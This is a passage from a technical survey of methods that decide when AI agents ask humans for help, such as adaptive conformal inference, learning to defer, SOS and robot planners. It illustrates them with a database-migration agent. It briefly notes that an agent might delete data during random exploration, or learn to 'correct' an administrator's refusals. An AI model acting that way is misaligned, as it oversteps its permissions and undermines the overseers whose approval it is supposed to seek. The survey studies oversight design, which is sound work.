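| Nothing yet | 0.100 | 90th smallest | Within 40 rows |
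| One miss | 0.055 | 94th smallest | Within 55 rows |
| Two misses | 0.010 | Largest | Within 80 rows |
| Three misses | −0.035 | None | Any number of rows |
| Three misses, then seven hits | 0.000 | None | Any number of rows |
| Three misses, then eight hits | 0.005 | Largest | Within 80 rows |
| Three misses, then 27 hits | 0.100 | 90th smallest | Within 40 rows |

After three misses in a row, α_t is below zero and no recorded score is large enough to serve as the cut-off, so the prediction set contains everything for eight steps, including the one at which α_t is exactly zero. If the agent also adds each new score to the calibration set, it needs only two misses after the move to the archive, instead of a dozen, before its prediction set reaches a score from after the change.

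Gibbs and Candès tested ACI on vote counts from about 3,000 US counties in the 2020 presidential election, arranged by time zone to imitate the order in which results arrive. With α_t fixed at 0.1, coverage (the share of outcomes inside the prediction sets) fell sharply whenever the time zone changed, but ACI kept it near 90%. ACI also did well at predicting the volatility of 12 stocks, including Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis, when the fixed method failed.

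### From a larger set to a request

Developers can use a prediction set to decide when an agent should ask for help. If the set contains actions, the agent acts when there is only one and asks otherwise, as the robot planner KnowNo does. If the set is a range of numbers, the agent asks when the range is too wide for the task.

Suppose the agent finds rows missing and gives a 70% probability that it should repeat the copy, 25% that it should accept the lower count and 5% that it should restore a backup. An action's score is one minus its probability. If the 90% quantile of past scores is 0.60, the prediction set includes only actions with a probability of at least 40%. Only repeating the copy qualifies, so the agent goes ahead. After a miss, ACI uses a higher quantile, whose value might be 0.80, and the minimum probability falls to 20%. The set now also includes accepting the lower count,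 so the agent asks for help even though its probabilities have not changed.

If an agent acts alone only when its set contains a single action, it can choose wrongly only when the set leaves out the right action, which is a miss. Its rate of wrong unaided actions therefore cannot exceed its rate of misses.

For the nightly row count, suppose the agent may act alone while its predicted range is less than 200 rows wide. The range starts at 80 rows wide and grows to 110 after the first miss and 160 after the second. After a third miss, the range includes every possible count, so the agent asks for help on each of the next eight nights.

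### How strong the guarantee is

Gibbs and Candès prove the long-run guarantee by adding up the updates. Over *T* steps, every intermediate value of α_t cancels, which mathematicians call telescoping, and leaves

α_{T+1} = α_1 + γ(α*T* − number of misses).

Rearranging gives the gap between the actual and target rates of misses:

(number of misses) / *T* − α = (α_1 − α_{T+1}) / (γ*T*).

It remains to show that α_t cannot wander far. When it is below zero, the set contains everything, so the next outcome is a hit and α_t rises. When it is above one, the set is empty, so the next outcome is a miss and α_t falls. A single update moves it by less than γ, so it always stays between −γ and 1 + γ. If it starts at α, the gap is at most

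(max{α, 1 − α} + γ) / (γ*T*).

The proof assumes nothing about the data, but it requires that α_t not be clipped to a fixed range. *When World Models Lie* (2026), which applies ACI to the errors of a world model, includes this condition in its statement of the guarantee.

With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.05, the maximum gap from this formula is 0.19 after 100 steps and 0.019 after 1,000. After 20 steps it is 0.95, which is too large to rule out any miss rate.

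Most of this slack allows for too few misses, and the same equation sets a tighter limit on excess misses. Since α_t cannot fall below −0.05, misses can exceed the target by at most (0.1 + 0.05) / 0.05 = 3. The agent can thus miss at most 13 times in 100 steps, against a target of ten, and at most five times in 20 steps, against a target of two. But ACI enforces this limit by producing sets that contain every possible outcome, so a low miss count may only show that the agent kept asking for help.

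The guarantee also provides almost no information about the next step. Angelopoulos, Candès and Tibshirani (2023), in *Conformal PID Control for Time Series Prediction*, point out that guaranteeing coverage at a particular step, with no assumptions about the data, would require infinitely wide sets. ACI controls only average coverage, so an agent that misses on every tenth step meets a 90% coverage target exactly, even if anyone watching could predict the next miss.

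### Whether ACI learns or only reacts

Bastani, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Practical Adversarial Multivalid Conformal Prediction*, object that a method can achieve the right coverage without learning anything. To reach 90%, it could output a set of every possible answer nine times out of ten and an empty set the other time.

ACI can behave similarly. Suppose the company has archived the closed accounts, and nobody updates the agent's predictions or its 99 recorded scores. Every new score is about 2,800. When α_t climbs back to 0.005, the set covers errors of up to 80 rows, and the next outcome is a miss. The miss lowers α_t to −0.040, and the set contains everything for the next nine nights, until α_t reaches 0.005 again. The agent therefore misses on exactly 10% of nights. If it may act alone when its set is under 200 rows wide, it asks for help on those nine nights and acts alone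 on the tenth, which is the only night its set is wrong.

Bastani and colleagues produced similar behaviour by sorting stock-market data by score, which led ACI to predict the whole possible range on most days. Their own method, MVP, chooses cut-offs from a fixed list and aims for the right coverage separately on the rounds that use each one. ACI would miss this target in the archive example, because its coverage is 100% on nights when the set contains everything and zero on nights when the cut-off is 80 rows.

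In *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts*, Gibbs and Candès (2023) call this a natural criticism and test whether it applies. They group the steps by the value of α_t and measure coverage in each group. A method that only corrected its past mistakes would have too many hits when α_t was low and too many misses when it was high. On data from four stocks, coverage was almost exactly 90% in most groups.

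This is good evidence for the method they tested, which was DtACI rather than plain ACI. DtACI runs eight copies of ACI with different step sizes and gives more weight to those that have done well recently. The calibration set also contained the latest 1,250 trading days, so it kept up with the market, unlike the outdated records in the archive example. MVP has a stronger guarantee, but in Gibbs and Candès's simulations of changing data it hardly adapted, while DtACI followed the changes.

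Asking for help more often after past misses can be reasonable if the extra requests come when the agent would otherwise be wrong. We can't determine this from long-run coverage.

Gui, Barber and Ma (2026), in *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage*, prove that strict control of the average makes some of this caution unavoidable. In an unchanging world, an ideal predictor whose sets miss at random 10% of the time will miss about 100 times in 1,000 steps, give or take nine or ten. ACI with a step size of 0.05 never misses more than 103 times in that span, so it has to enlarge its sets even when the extra misses are due to chance.

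Gui and colleagues show that a looser limit avoids this problem. If the permitted gap between the actual and target miss rates shrinks no faster than 1/√*T*, a method can stay within it and still improve as fast as ordinary conformal prediction on unchanging data. ACI's permitted gap shrinks much faster, as 1/*T*. The method Gui and colleagues propose uses ordinary conformal sets and overrides them only when the next outcome could break the limit. An agent built this way would treat occasional misses as noise and ask for help once too many had accumulated. *Optimal training-conditional regret for online conformal prediction* (2026) describes a similar method, which declares a shift when the accumulated coverage error passes a threshold. Gui and colleagues leave open how to combine their limit with accurate, informative sets when the data drift.

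### Quantile tracking and the choice of step size

Plain ACI takes no account of the size of a miss. Being wrong by 81 rows lowers α_t exactly as much as being wrong by 2,800. Angelopoulos and colleagues instead adjust the cut-off *q* directly, a method they call quantile tracking:

*q*_{t+1} = *q*_t + η(err_t − α).

Here η is a step size in the same units as the score. If η is 20 rows, a miss raises the cut-off by 18 rows and a hit lowers it by 2. Three misses in a row would raise the cut-off from 40 rows to 94, whereas ACI would produce a set containing everything. If all scores lie between −*b* and *b*, the gap between the actual and target miss rates is at most (*b* + η) / (η*T*). ACI is a special case that tracks where each score ranks among past scores instead of the score itself.

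Quantile tracking can be very slow if η is too small. With η at 20 rows, the agent would have to miss 154 times in a row before its set covered an error of 2,800. Angelopoulos and colleagues usually set η to a tenth of the largest recent score. Before the move to the archive, η is therefore 8 rows, and a small miss raises the cut-off by about 7. After the first error of 2,800, η becomes 280 and the cut-off jumps from 40 rows to 292. The set is still far too narrow to cover the next error, but it is more than 200 rows wide, so the agent asks for help after a single miss. Setting η this way lets the agent judge one error by its size, as the agent with 2,800 missing rows needed to do.

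ACI's step size involves a similar choice, because larger steps react faster but make the sets less stable. Gibbs and Candès used 0.005 in their 2021 experiments, a tenth of the value in the worked example. An agent with that step size would need 23 misses in a row before its set contained everything, and the permitted gap would be 181/*T* instead of 19/*T*. *AdaptiveConformal* (Susmann, Chambaz and Josse, 2023) shows intervals swinging more widely as the step size grows, while overall coverage stays near its target. An agent could therefore stay near its coverage target while alternating between asking about everything and asking about nothing.

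Under simplifying assumptions, Gibbs and Candès's bound on the error at individual steps is smallest when the step size γ is √(2*d*), where *d* is the average change in the ideal α_t from one step to the next. For example, a step size of 0.05 suits an environment where *d* is 0.00125. Nobody knows *d* in advance, so DtACI runs several step sizes at once. *Efficient conformal prediction intervals for time series* (2026) likewise combines several controllers.

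All these updates come only after a miss. Angelopoulos and colleagues call quantile tracking "merely reactive" and add a second model that forecasts the next score. They tested this on four-week-ahead forecasts of COVID-19 deaths in California. During ten weeks of the winter wave of 2020–21, the 80% intervals from the forecast used in official US communications missed eight times, while theirs missed three. The second model had learned from forecasting errors in other states. An agent could similarly become more cautious after errors in other agents' runs, before it made the same error itself.

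### Retrospective adjustment

After a shift, old scores can keep an agent cautious for too long. Suppose it misses several times, then learns about the archive and corrects its predictions. The scores of 2,800 from those misses stay in its calibration set and keep its ranges wide, even though the corrected model would not have made those errors.

In *Online Conformal Inference with Retrospective Adjustment for Faster Adaptation to Distribution Shift*, Jun and Ohn (2026) refit the model after each new outcome and rescore each recent case by the error the model would have made if that case had been left out of the data. They then build the next prediction set from these revised scores and update α_t as usual. The aim is to shorten the recovery time, the number of steps coverage takes to return to its target after a change.

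Jun and Ohn compared two versions of ACI, with the same underlying model, in a simulation where the relationship between inputs and outcomes changed abruptly after 250 of 1,000 steps. The version that kept its old scores covered 95.5% of outcomes, well above the 90% target, with an average interval width of 4.13. The version with retrospective adjustment covered 90.5% with an average width of 2.89, which is 30% narrower. In a second simulation, retrospective adjustment reduced the width by 19%. An agent that asks for help when its interval is too wide would therefore make fewer needless requests once it had repaired its model.

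The migration agent would still ask for help for eight steps after three misses, because recomputing scores does not change α_t. The method also depends on a shortcut that works only for linear smoothers, which are simple models whose predictions are weighted sums of past outcomes. A language-model agent would have to redo its past predictions, which could take a lot of computation, and it might remember the answers.

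### Costly errors and unseen outcomes

An agent can have good coverage and still be unsafe, because ACI gives every miss the same weight. Suppose an agent reads logs 90 times and deletes data ten times. If it is wrong only in its predictions about the deletions, and wrong about all ten, its coverage is still 90%. MVP partly fixes this by also controlling coverage within groups of cases that a developer names in advance, such as deletions. But this guarantee also applies to an average, and it is loose for a group of only ten cases.

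ACI must also observe each outcome before it can respond. The agent can check a row count every night, but a set of actions is harder to check, because an agent that acts alone may never find out that another action was the right one. A customer whose record has disappeared might not complain for months. *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Delayed Feedback* (El Halabi and Brandt, 2026) shows that if outcomes arrive τ steps late, the permitted gap in the miss rate grows by a factor of τ. In the worked example, a delay of ten steps would raise it to 0.19 after 1,000 steps and to 1.9 after 100, which sets no limit because the gap can never exceed 1.

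An agent sometimes never learns whether its prediction was right. Plain ACI has no rule for a missing outcome, so developers have to choose one. If they count it as a hit, every unnoticed error raises α_t by 0.005 and makes the agent slightly less likely to ask next time. Intermittent quantile tracking, a variant that researchers have tried with robots, is designed for feedback that comes only some of the time.

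## Learning to defer when the world or the helper changes

Adaptive conformal inference counts the agent's misses but does not measure whether a helper would have done better. Learning to defer makes that comparison by using data to learn which cases the system should answer itself and which it should pass to a helper. The original methods learn the comparison once, before use. Newer ones keep learning during use, so recent errors can change how often the agent asks for help.

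### The classical rule

In an older approach called rejection learning, a model may decline to answer and take a fixed loss, so only its own confidence matters. If that loss is a fifth of the loss from a wrong answer, the model should answer whenever it is at least 80% sure. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel replaced the fixed loss in *Predict Responsibly* (2017) with the helper's expected loss plus a penalty for deferring. A model that is unsure whether a mole is a melanoma should therefore still answer if the doctor is even less accurate on such cases.

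Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, write the combined loss of agent and helper as a single formula. Let *x* be what the agent sees, *y* the right answer, *h*(*x*) the agent's answer and *m* the helper's. The rule *r*(*x*) is 1 if the agent defers and 0 if it acts alone, and *c*(*x*) is the price of asking. If a wrong answer costs 1, the expected loss is

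*L*(*h*, *r*) = E[(1 − *r*(*x*)) × 1{*h*(*x*) ≠ *y*} + *r*(*x*) × (1{*m* ≠ *y*} + *c*(*x*))],

where 1{…} equals 1 if the statement in braces is true and 0 otherwise. To minimise this loss, the agent should defer when

P(*h*(*x*) ≠ *y* | *x*) ≥ P(*m* ≠ *y* | *x*) + *c*(*x*).

Suppose the migration agent has to decide whether a copy with missing rows is complete, and asking the administrator costs 0.05.

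| Situation | Agent's error rate | Administrator's error rate | Loss from acting alone | Loss from asking | Defer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing has changed | 10% | 8% | 0.10 | 0.13 | No |
| Accounts archived, administrator knows | 40% | 8% | 0.40 | 0.13 | Yes |
| Accounts archived, administrator doesn't know | 40% | 38% | 0.40 | 0.43 | No |
| Inexperienced new administrator | 10% | 30% | 0.10 | 0.35 | No |

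A training algorithm cannot easily minimise this loss directly, because the loss jumps whenever a decision changes. Mozannar and Sontag instead take an ordinary classifier, which has one output for each possible answer, and add an output for deferring. Training raises the output for the right answer and, if the helper was right, the output for deferring. When asking carries no penalty, ideal training makes each answer's output proportional to the probability that the answer is right. The deferring output is then proportional, by the same factor, to the probability that the helper is right, so choosing the largest output applies the rule.

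Training the two parts together also lets a simple model specialise. In one of Mozannar and Sontag's examples, the helper is perfect on the larger of two groups of cases, and the model can only separate answers with a straight line. A model trained without the helper looks for one line to fit all the cases and probably fits neither group well. Training it with the helper lets it leave the large group to the helper and fit the small one.

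### Why a fixed rule ignores recent errors

The rule *r* depends only on *x*, so it gives the same decision after ten errors in a row as after none. This is correct under Mozannar and Sontag's assumption that all cases are independent draws from one unchanging distribution, because the latest errors are then noise and the training data already show how often the agent fails. But if the agent learned its rule under the conditions in the first row of the table, it will keep acting alone after the company archives the accounts.

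A developer could add the number of recent errors to *x*. But if the training data contain no shift, that number predicts nothing, and the agent learns to ignore it. Specialisation also causes a problem when the helper changes. If the administrator who handled the large group leaves, the agent has to take over the cases it never learned to handle.

### Helpers that change together

*Learning-to-Defer in Non-Stationary Time Series via Switching State-Space Models* (Montreuil, Yu and colleagues, 2026) presents L2D-SLDS, a forecasting system that tracks such changes. In each round, the system either issues its own forecast or pays a fee for a helper's. Its penalty is the squared error of the forecast plus any fee. It first learns from an archive of every available helper's past forecasts and the true outcomes. In use, it receives the outcome of every round but only the helper forecasts it pays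 for.

In the underlying model, outcomes and forecasts depend on hidden quantities that change over time. A shared state affects the outcome and all the helpers, and each helper also has a private state. A hidden regime, which can switch abruptly, determines how these states evolve. In the migration example, the shared state might reflect the size of the customer base, and a private state might reflect one administrator's habit of forgetting the archive.

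Because the model covers all the helpers jointly, the system can use one helper's answer to learn about others it did not consult. Suppose administrator A's forecast is 100 rows lower than expected, and the covariance between A's and B's forecasts is 0.8 times the variance of A's. The system then lowers its expectation of B's forecast by 80 rows. It can also update its beliefs about a helper who is away, so it doesn't have to relearn about them from the beginning when they return.

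To decide whom to ask, the system estimates each helper's squared error. For a helper's forecast *H* and an outcome *Y*, this is

E(*H* − *Y*)² = (E*H* − E*Y*)² + Var(*H*) + Var(*Y*) − 2Cov(*H*, *Y*).

The covariance at the end measures how much the helper's forecasts vary with the truth in ways the system cannot predict. An administrator who hears about purges in advance will forecast fewer rows on the nights when fewer appear. The administrator is therefore worth asking even if the agent's forecasts are just as good on average.

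The system always takes the option with the lowest predicted cost. It never needs to ask at random, because it sees the outcome whether or not it asks and so keeps learning about its own errors. Montreuil and colleagues prove that its total regret over *T* rounds grows no faster than √*T*. They measure regret against an ideal system that has the same information, knows the true probabilities and may change its choice every round. The guarantee holds only if at least one of the fitted models is very accurate, and either the archive rules out the inaccurate models or the live outcomes reveal how the costs of the options differ. The system keeps the dynamics it learned from the archive, so it could fail under a kind of shift that the archive does not contain.

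On data from Delhi, Jena and Melbourne, L2D-SLDS had a lower average cost than eight rival methods. It beat the best rival by 9.6% in Jena but by less than 2% in Delhi and Melbourne. As the fee for consulting a helper rose in the Jena test, the share of rounds in which L2D-SLDS consulted one fell from 100% to zero. In a simulation with regime switches, allowing for them reduced the cost by 43%. When nothing switched, allowing for switches raised the cost slightly, from 0.114 to 0.116. All the helpers in the real-data tests were simple statistical models, whose forecasts are easier to archive than people's judgments.

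### Helpers who come and go

An agent often gets less feedback than a forecaster. If it answers a customer's question wrongly, it may learn that the answer was wrong but not what the right answer was or what a helper would have said. Dang, Montreuil and colleagues (2026) study this case in *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts*. In each round, the system picks an answer from a fixed list or defers to one of the available helpers. It observes only whether that choice was correct and, if it deferred, what the helper cost. Helpers may come and go, and their accuracy may change over time.

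With so little feedback, the system has to experiment. At round *t*, it chooses at random with probability *t*^(−1/3), capped at one half, which is 10% at round 1,000 and 1% at round 1,000,000. It chooses from every possible answer and every available helper. This is harmless when sorting news stories, but it might lead the migration agent to delete a database.

The expected regret grows no faster than *T*^(2/3), so cutting the average regret per round in half can take eight times as many rounds. The bound improves to √*T* if one option is almost certainly best in every round. Both results assume that a simple linear rule can represent the ideal choices well, and both compare the system with the best single rule in hindsight. If a helper gets worse halfway through, a single rule can respond only if its inputs reveal the change, for example by including the date.

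Dang and colleagues tested the method on 100,000 news stories in four categories. Each of three simulated helpers was always right about two categories and guessed at the others. During the run, the first helper's expertise moved from categories 1 and 2 to categories 3 and 4, and the other two helpers also changed. The system's accuracy rose during this drift, and the helpers it chose were usually right. These results are encouraging, but the experiments used a different update rule from the one in the proofs.

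### Correcting the helper's answers

A helper can be worth asking even if their answers are wrong, as long as their errors are predictable. Suppose the administrator's forecasts of the row count are always 300 too high because they include test accounts, while the agent's own forecasts are typically off by 100. A system that must use the administrator's answers unchanged should never ask, but one that subtracts 300 from them would forecast perfectly.

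In *A Query Is Not a Commitment*, Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues (2026) let the system learn such corrections. Before asking, the system chooses a helper and sets a formula for adjusting the helper's answer based on how far it differs from the system's own prediction. The system sees only the answers it requests, but it observes the outcome of every round.

The difficulty is that a half-learned correction makes a good helper look bad. If the agent has learned to subtract only 150, its corrected forecast is still off by 150, which is worse than acting alone. It may then stop asking and never finish learning the correction. The algorithm avoids this trap by asking when

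estimated loss alone − estimated loss with help − fee + bonus > 0.

Here the loss with help is the loss after the best possible correction. The bonus is larger when the system is less certain about that loss, so it keeps asking a helper who might still be useful. The algorithm also gives less weight to early results that could mislead it.

With high probability, regret grows no faster than √*T* × log(*T* + 1). Regret is measured against an ideal system that knows the true probabilities but must also choose its helper and correction before it sees the answer. The proof assumes that one fixed formula gives each helper's best correction in all circumstances. The administrator's bias may therefore depend on the day of the week, but it cannot change for reasons missing from the agent's information. The theorem covers learning how a helper errs, and it gives less assurance when the helper changes.

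On one synthetic and three weather datasets, the method's costs were 1.7% to 7.3% lower than those of the best of seven rival methods that used answers unchanged. When Montreuil and colleagues gave a more standard decision rule the same ability to correct answers, it did equally well on three of the four datasets. Most of the gain therefore seems to come from correcting answers, and little from the new rule for when to ask. Correcting answers suits forecasts much better than approvals, because an agent that learned to "correct" an administrator's refusals would defeat the purpose of asking permission.

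### When the agent and the helper fail together

All three methods compare the agent with the helper, so an error matters only if it changes the difference between them. In the table, the move to the archive raises the agent's error rate from 10% to 40%. This is a good reason to ask an administrator who knows about the archive. If the administrator doesn't know about it, their error rate rises by the same amount and asking still isn't worthwhile. An agent that considers only its own errors would ask in both cases.

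Agents and helpers often fail on the same tasks, as the two models did in Shaikh's programming test. An agent can estimate this overlap only if it records how helpers perform after its own errors. L2D-SLDS gets some of this information from its archive, and each new answer adds more.

A shift that hurts both the agent and the helper may give the agent reason to do less, even though it gives no reason to defer. In learning to defer, either the agent or the helper must answer. The migration agent has other options, such as leaving both databases alone or looking for the missing accounts. When the agent has a 40% chance of error and the helper is no better, these options are much safer than deleting the old database.

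### Limiting missed help

The expected-cost rule requires a price for each request and each error, which developers may not know. Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Decision Support for AI Agents*, ask them to choose a tolerable rate of missed help instead. The agent first produces an answer *Y*₀ alone. If it asks for help, it then produces a second answer, *Y*₁. A variable *g* is 1 if help made the result materially better and 0 otherwise. For questions with a right answer, *g* is 1 only if *Y*₀ is wrong and *Y*₁ is right. The value of support is the chance of this improvement, given the task and the first answer:

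val(*x*, *y*₀) = P(*g* = 1 | *x*, *y*₀).

Let *a* be 1 if the agent asks and 0 if it acts alone. The aim is to make as few requests as possible while keeping

P(*a* = 0 | *g* = 1) ≤ ε.

The rate of missed help is how often the agent acts alone when help would improve the result. If help would improve 20 tasks out of 100 and the agent acts alone on four of those 20, the rate is four out of 20, or 20%.

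Kiyani and colleagues prove that the best policy is to ask whenever the value of support exceeds a fixed threshold, breaking ties at random if necessary. Every request counts equally towards the total, but requests with a higher value prevent more missed help, so the agent should start with the most valuable requests and stop once it meets the limit.

Suppose help has a 60% chance of improving each of 20 tasks, a 20% chance for each of another 30 and a 4% chance for each of the remaining 50. On average, help would improve 12 + 6 + 2 = 20 tasks. To miss at most 10% of these, the agent must ask for help on at least 18. It can reach 18 on average by asking about every task in the first two groups, which takes 50 requests. Asking at random would take 90.

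This criterion leaves out the harm that help can do. When Qwen-2.5-7B diagnosed patients, help corrected its answer in 10.6% of cases. Yet its overall accuracy fell from 37.4% to 36.9%, so help must have turned a right answer into a wrong one in about 11.1% of cases. The missed-help rate takes only the corrections into account. It also weights all improvements equally, although failing to ask before a deletion is far worse than failing to ask about a log file. Kiyani and colleagues leave differences in the size of the benefit and the burden of asking to future work.

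### Why the agent must sometimes ask at random

In practice, nobody knows the exact value of support. Kiyani and colleagues' algorithm, Strategic Oversight for Support-seeking (SOS), gives each case a score *s*_t between 0 and 1 that estimates it. If the score reaches the current threshold λ_t, the agent asks. If not, it still asks with a small probability μ. Let *p*_t be the resulting chance of a request, which is 1 or μ, and let α be the target rate of missed help. After each round, the threshold becomes

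λ_{t+1} = λ_t − η × (*g*_t *a*_t / *p*_t) × [(1 − *p*_t) × 1{*s*_t < λ_t} − α],

where η is a step size. This is a form of quantile tracking, adapted to feedback that arrives only when the agent asks. With η = 0.01, μ = 0.1 and α = 0.2, the threshold changes as follows.

| What happens | Change in the threshold |
|---|---|
| The agent acts alone | None |
| The agent asks, but help brings no improvement | None |
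| The score reaches the threshold and help improves the result | Rises by 0.002 |
| The score is below the threshold, but a random request improves the result | Falls by 0.07 |

The random requests are essential because the agent can learn whether help would have been useful only by asking. Without them, it would never discover that it had missed useful help, so nothing would lower the threshold. Each useful request would still raise the threshold a little, and the agent would gradually stop asking without seeing any evidence of a problem. With μ = 0.1, the agent discovers only about one in ten of the useful cases below the threshold, so the formula divides by *p*_t to make each discovery count for ten.

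Let *N* be the number of rounds so far in which help would have improved the result. With probability at least 1 − δ, the rate of missed help is at most

α + (1 + 2η/μ)/(η*N*) + √(8 log(4/δ)/(μ*N*)) + 4 log(4/δ)/(3μ*N*).

The bound holds for any tasks, agent and helper, even if the scores are poor. Poor scores only lead to more requests. The target must be below 1 − μ, and the step size must stay constant.

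The bound is weak until *N* is very large. With the settings above and δ = 0.05, it allows a missed-help rate of 97% after 1,000 useful cases and 26% after 100,000, against a target of 20%. If help improves one task in five, the agent would need half a million tasks to reach 100,000 useful cases. More frequent random requests tighten the bound but also add needless requests.

### SOS compared with agents that decide for themselves

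Kiyani and colleagues tested SOS on four kinds of task:

- In medical diagnosis, help supplied further history, examination findings and laboratory results.
- For questions about tables, the agent could run database queries.
- In household planning, a resident described where objects were and what constraints applied.
- On hard mathematics problems, a stronger model gave hints.

The agents were Qwen-2.5-7B, Gemini-2.5-Flash and GPT-4o-mini, all well behind current models. In the baseline, each model answered and then decided for itself whether to ask for help. The table gives each model's rate of missed help. The figure in brackets is the rate it would have if it made the same number of requests at random, which is one minus its request rate.

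| Task | Qwen-2.5-7B | Gemini-2.5-Flash | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical diagnosis | 71% (77%) | 53% (53%) | 28% (46%) |
| Questions about tables | 11% (24%) | 43% (54%) | 63% (70%) |
| Household planning | 58% (58%) | 34% (37%) | 46% (51%) |
| Mathematics | 71% (72%) | 14% (35%) | 37% (47%) |

In three of the twelve pairs of task and model, the model's choices were at most a percentage point better than chance. Models that did better could still ask for help far more often than they needed it. Gemini asked for help on 65% of the mathematics problems, although help would have improved only 4% of its answers.

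The next test was whether SOS could match each baseline's rate of missed help with fewer requests. Its simplest score, the model's stated confidence, gave erratic results and sometimes led to more requests than the baseline. The second type, the representation score, did not use this confidence and was learned from a numerical summary of the task. It reduced requests in all 12 pairs. The third type, the anchored score, applied a learned correction to the model's stated confidence and reduced requests in 11 of the 12 pairs. It worked best when the stated confidence was informative, as with Gemini on mathematics, and did worse when it was misleading.

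This is good evidence that a small learned component can choose requests better than these models could. It does not show that SOS makes missed help rare, because the targets were the baselines' own rates, which were as high as 71%. A developer who wanted a rate of 5% would need more requests, and the comparison doesn't show how many. The experiments also used known right answers or reference plans to determine whether help improved the result, and a deployed agent seldom has these. Kiyani and colleagues suggest that when help is reliable, any change in the agent's answer can count as an improvement. But if the administrator's knowledge is out of date, this shortcut would count bad advice as help.

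### What SOS does after a surprise

The SOS threshold falls only when the agent makes a random request and discovers useful help it would otherwise have missed. A surprise about the world, such as the migration agent finding 7,200 rows instead of 10,000, does not change it. With μ = 0.1, the agent would miss nine useful chances to ask, on average, before it discovered one. That may be acceptable for questions about tables, but it is far too slow for deletions.

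SOS also responds unevenly when the helper changes, because its threshold moves only after help has improved a result. If the helper becomes useless, the threshold stays where it is, and an agent with a fixed score would keep making the same requests. A learned score can correct this because it is also updated after requests that didn't help.

Developers could make SOS respond to surprises by adding recent prediction errors to the inputs to its score. The algorithm would then learn whether those errors predict that help will be useful. The score would rise after errors caused by a shift that the helper understood, but not after errors that the helper also made. Kiyani and colleagues did not test this, and their scores used only the task description and, in some versions, the model's confidence.

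## Experiments with robots that ask for help

Robots are well suited to testing whether an agent should ask for help more after prediction errors, because they can compare their predictions with their sensor readings many times a second. However, KnowNo, a robot planner that later work often builds on, does not use past errors to decide whether to ask for help.

### KnowNo and its fixed threshold

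*Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) describes KnowNo, a method for robots that take instructions in everyday language. Suppose someone tells a robot to put the bowl in the microwave, but there is a metal bowl and a plastic bowl on the counter. A language model writes four possible next steps, and the software adds a fifth option for anything not listed. The model then chooses among the five as in a multiple-choice question, and the probability it gives each letter serves as its confidence in that option. Conformal prediction keeps every option above a minimum probability. If more than one is left, the robot shows them to a person, who picks one.

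Ren and colleagues set the minimum probability using about 400 example scenarios with known right answers. The robot then chooses the right plan at least as often as the developer's target, provided that new scenarios resemble the examples and the person always answers correctly. For tasks with several steps, the researchers score each example by the lowest probability the model gave to a correct step, so that this guarantee covers the whole task.

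Ren and colleagues tested KnowNo on a robot arm that sorted toy food according to a person's tastes, and on a wheeled robot that moved or threw away objects in an office kitchen.

| | Sorting food | Kitchen tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Target rate of right plans | 75% | 85% |
| Actual rate of right plans | 76% | 87% |
| Tasks completed | 74% | 76% |
| Tasks completed by a robot that never asks | 38% | 51% |
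| Steps on which the robot asked | 58% | 67% |

Help roughly doubled the completion rate in the sorting task, but the robot asked at least once in 92% of trials. Ren and colleagues made the instructions ambiguous on purpose, so these rates are a poor guide to how often a household robot would need to ask. A simpler rule, which added options until their probabilities reached a set total, had to ask for help on 72% of sorting steps and 81% of kitchen tasks to get as many plans right as KnowNo. In a test without a robot, KnowNo also met its target with GPT-3.5, which was biased toward some answer letters, but it had to ask for help 86% of the time.

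In the kitchen, the robot had the right plan 87% of the time but finished only 76% of tasks, so it failed to carry out about one correct plan in eight. KnowNo's guarantee does not cover these physical failures. If the robot drops a bowl, the language model may receive a new description of the scene and change its probabilities. But the minimum probability, which was set using the example scenarios, does not change even after ten wrong plans in a row. So KnowNo shows that a robot can ask usefully when an instruction is unclear, but it does not test whether a robot should ask more after a surprise.

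*When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (2026) adds a world model to this design to forecast what each of the robot's possible behaviours would lead to. According to the paper, conformal prediction makes up for poor confidence scores by producing large prediction sets, which lead the robot to ask too often. To fix this, the paper has the model first list what the person might have meant, with a probability for each meaning.

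### An expert who changes the goal

*Conformalized Interactive Imitation Learning* (Zhao, Simmons and colleagues, 2024) describes a robot that becomes more likely to ask for help after its predictions prove wrong. The robot learns by copying an expert's demonstrations. When it works alone, it predicts the action the expert would take and sets a range around that prediction. It asks for help when the range is too wide. If the expert's actual action falls outside the range, the robot makes later ranges wider.

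The difficulty is that the robot sees the expert's action only when it asks or when the expert steps in. Intermittent quantile tracking, the method Zhao and colleagues devised for this, adjusts the size of the box by

*q*_{t+1} = *q*_t + (η / *p*_t) × (err_t − α) × obs_t.

Here obs_t is 1 if the robot sees the expert's action and 0 if not, and *p*_t is the chance of seeing it. The other symbols mean the same as in ordinary quantile tracking. The cut-off *q* changes only when the robot gets feedback, and the formula then divides the change by *p*_t, as SOS does. The average change is therefore *p*_t × (η / *p*_t) × (err_t − α) = η(err_t − α), the same as if the robot had received feedback every time.

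In the row-count example, if an administrator checks the count on only one night in five, a miss on a checked night should raise the cut-off by 90 rows instead of 18, and a hit should lower it by 10 instead of 2.

Zhao and colleagues' bound on the long-run miss rate resembles the one for ordinary quantile tracking. It makes sense only as an average over the random pattern of feedback, because an unreported error cannot change the cut-off. The division also assumes that the robot knows *p*_t and that the expert is no more likely to step in when the robot is wrong. Attentive supervisors step in mostly when they see a mistake, so the robot would count too many misses and ask too often.

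The full system, ConformalDAgger, adds the expert's latest actions to the robot's training data after each episode. Zhao and colleagues tested it on a simulated robot that carried a cup to a goal. The robot first learned from ten demonstrations, then went through 15 episodes, each with two runs of at most 100 steps. The expert intervened without being asked on about 20% of steps. At episode 5, the expert switched to a different goal.

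In that episode, the expert's share of the steps rose from about 20% to about 60% with ConformalDAgger. It rose to only about 30% with EnsembleDAgger, an older method in which the robot asks for help when three versions of its policy disagree and a safety classifier also predicts that its action will differ from the expert's. ConformalDAgger's miss rate peaked at 0.4 and settled at about 0.2, while EnsembleDAgger's peaked at 1.0 and settled at about 0.4. This comparison somewhat favours ConformalDAgger, because EnsembleDAgger is not designed to achieve a particular miss rate. Zhao and colleagues had to construct EnsembleDAgger's prediction intervals from the spread of the three policies. But the extra requests under ConformalDAgger did help the retrained robot move towards the new goal sooner.

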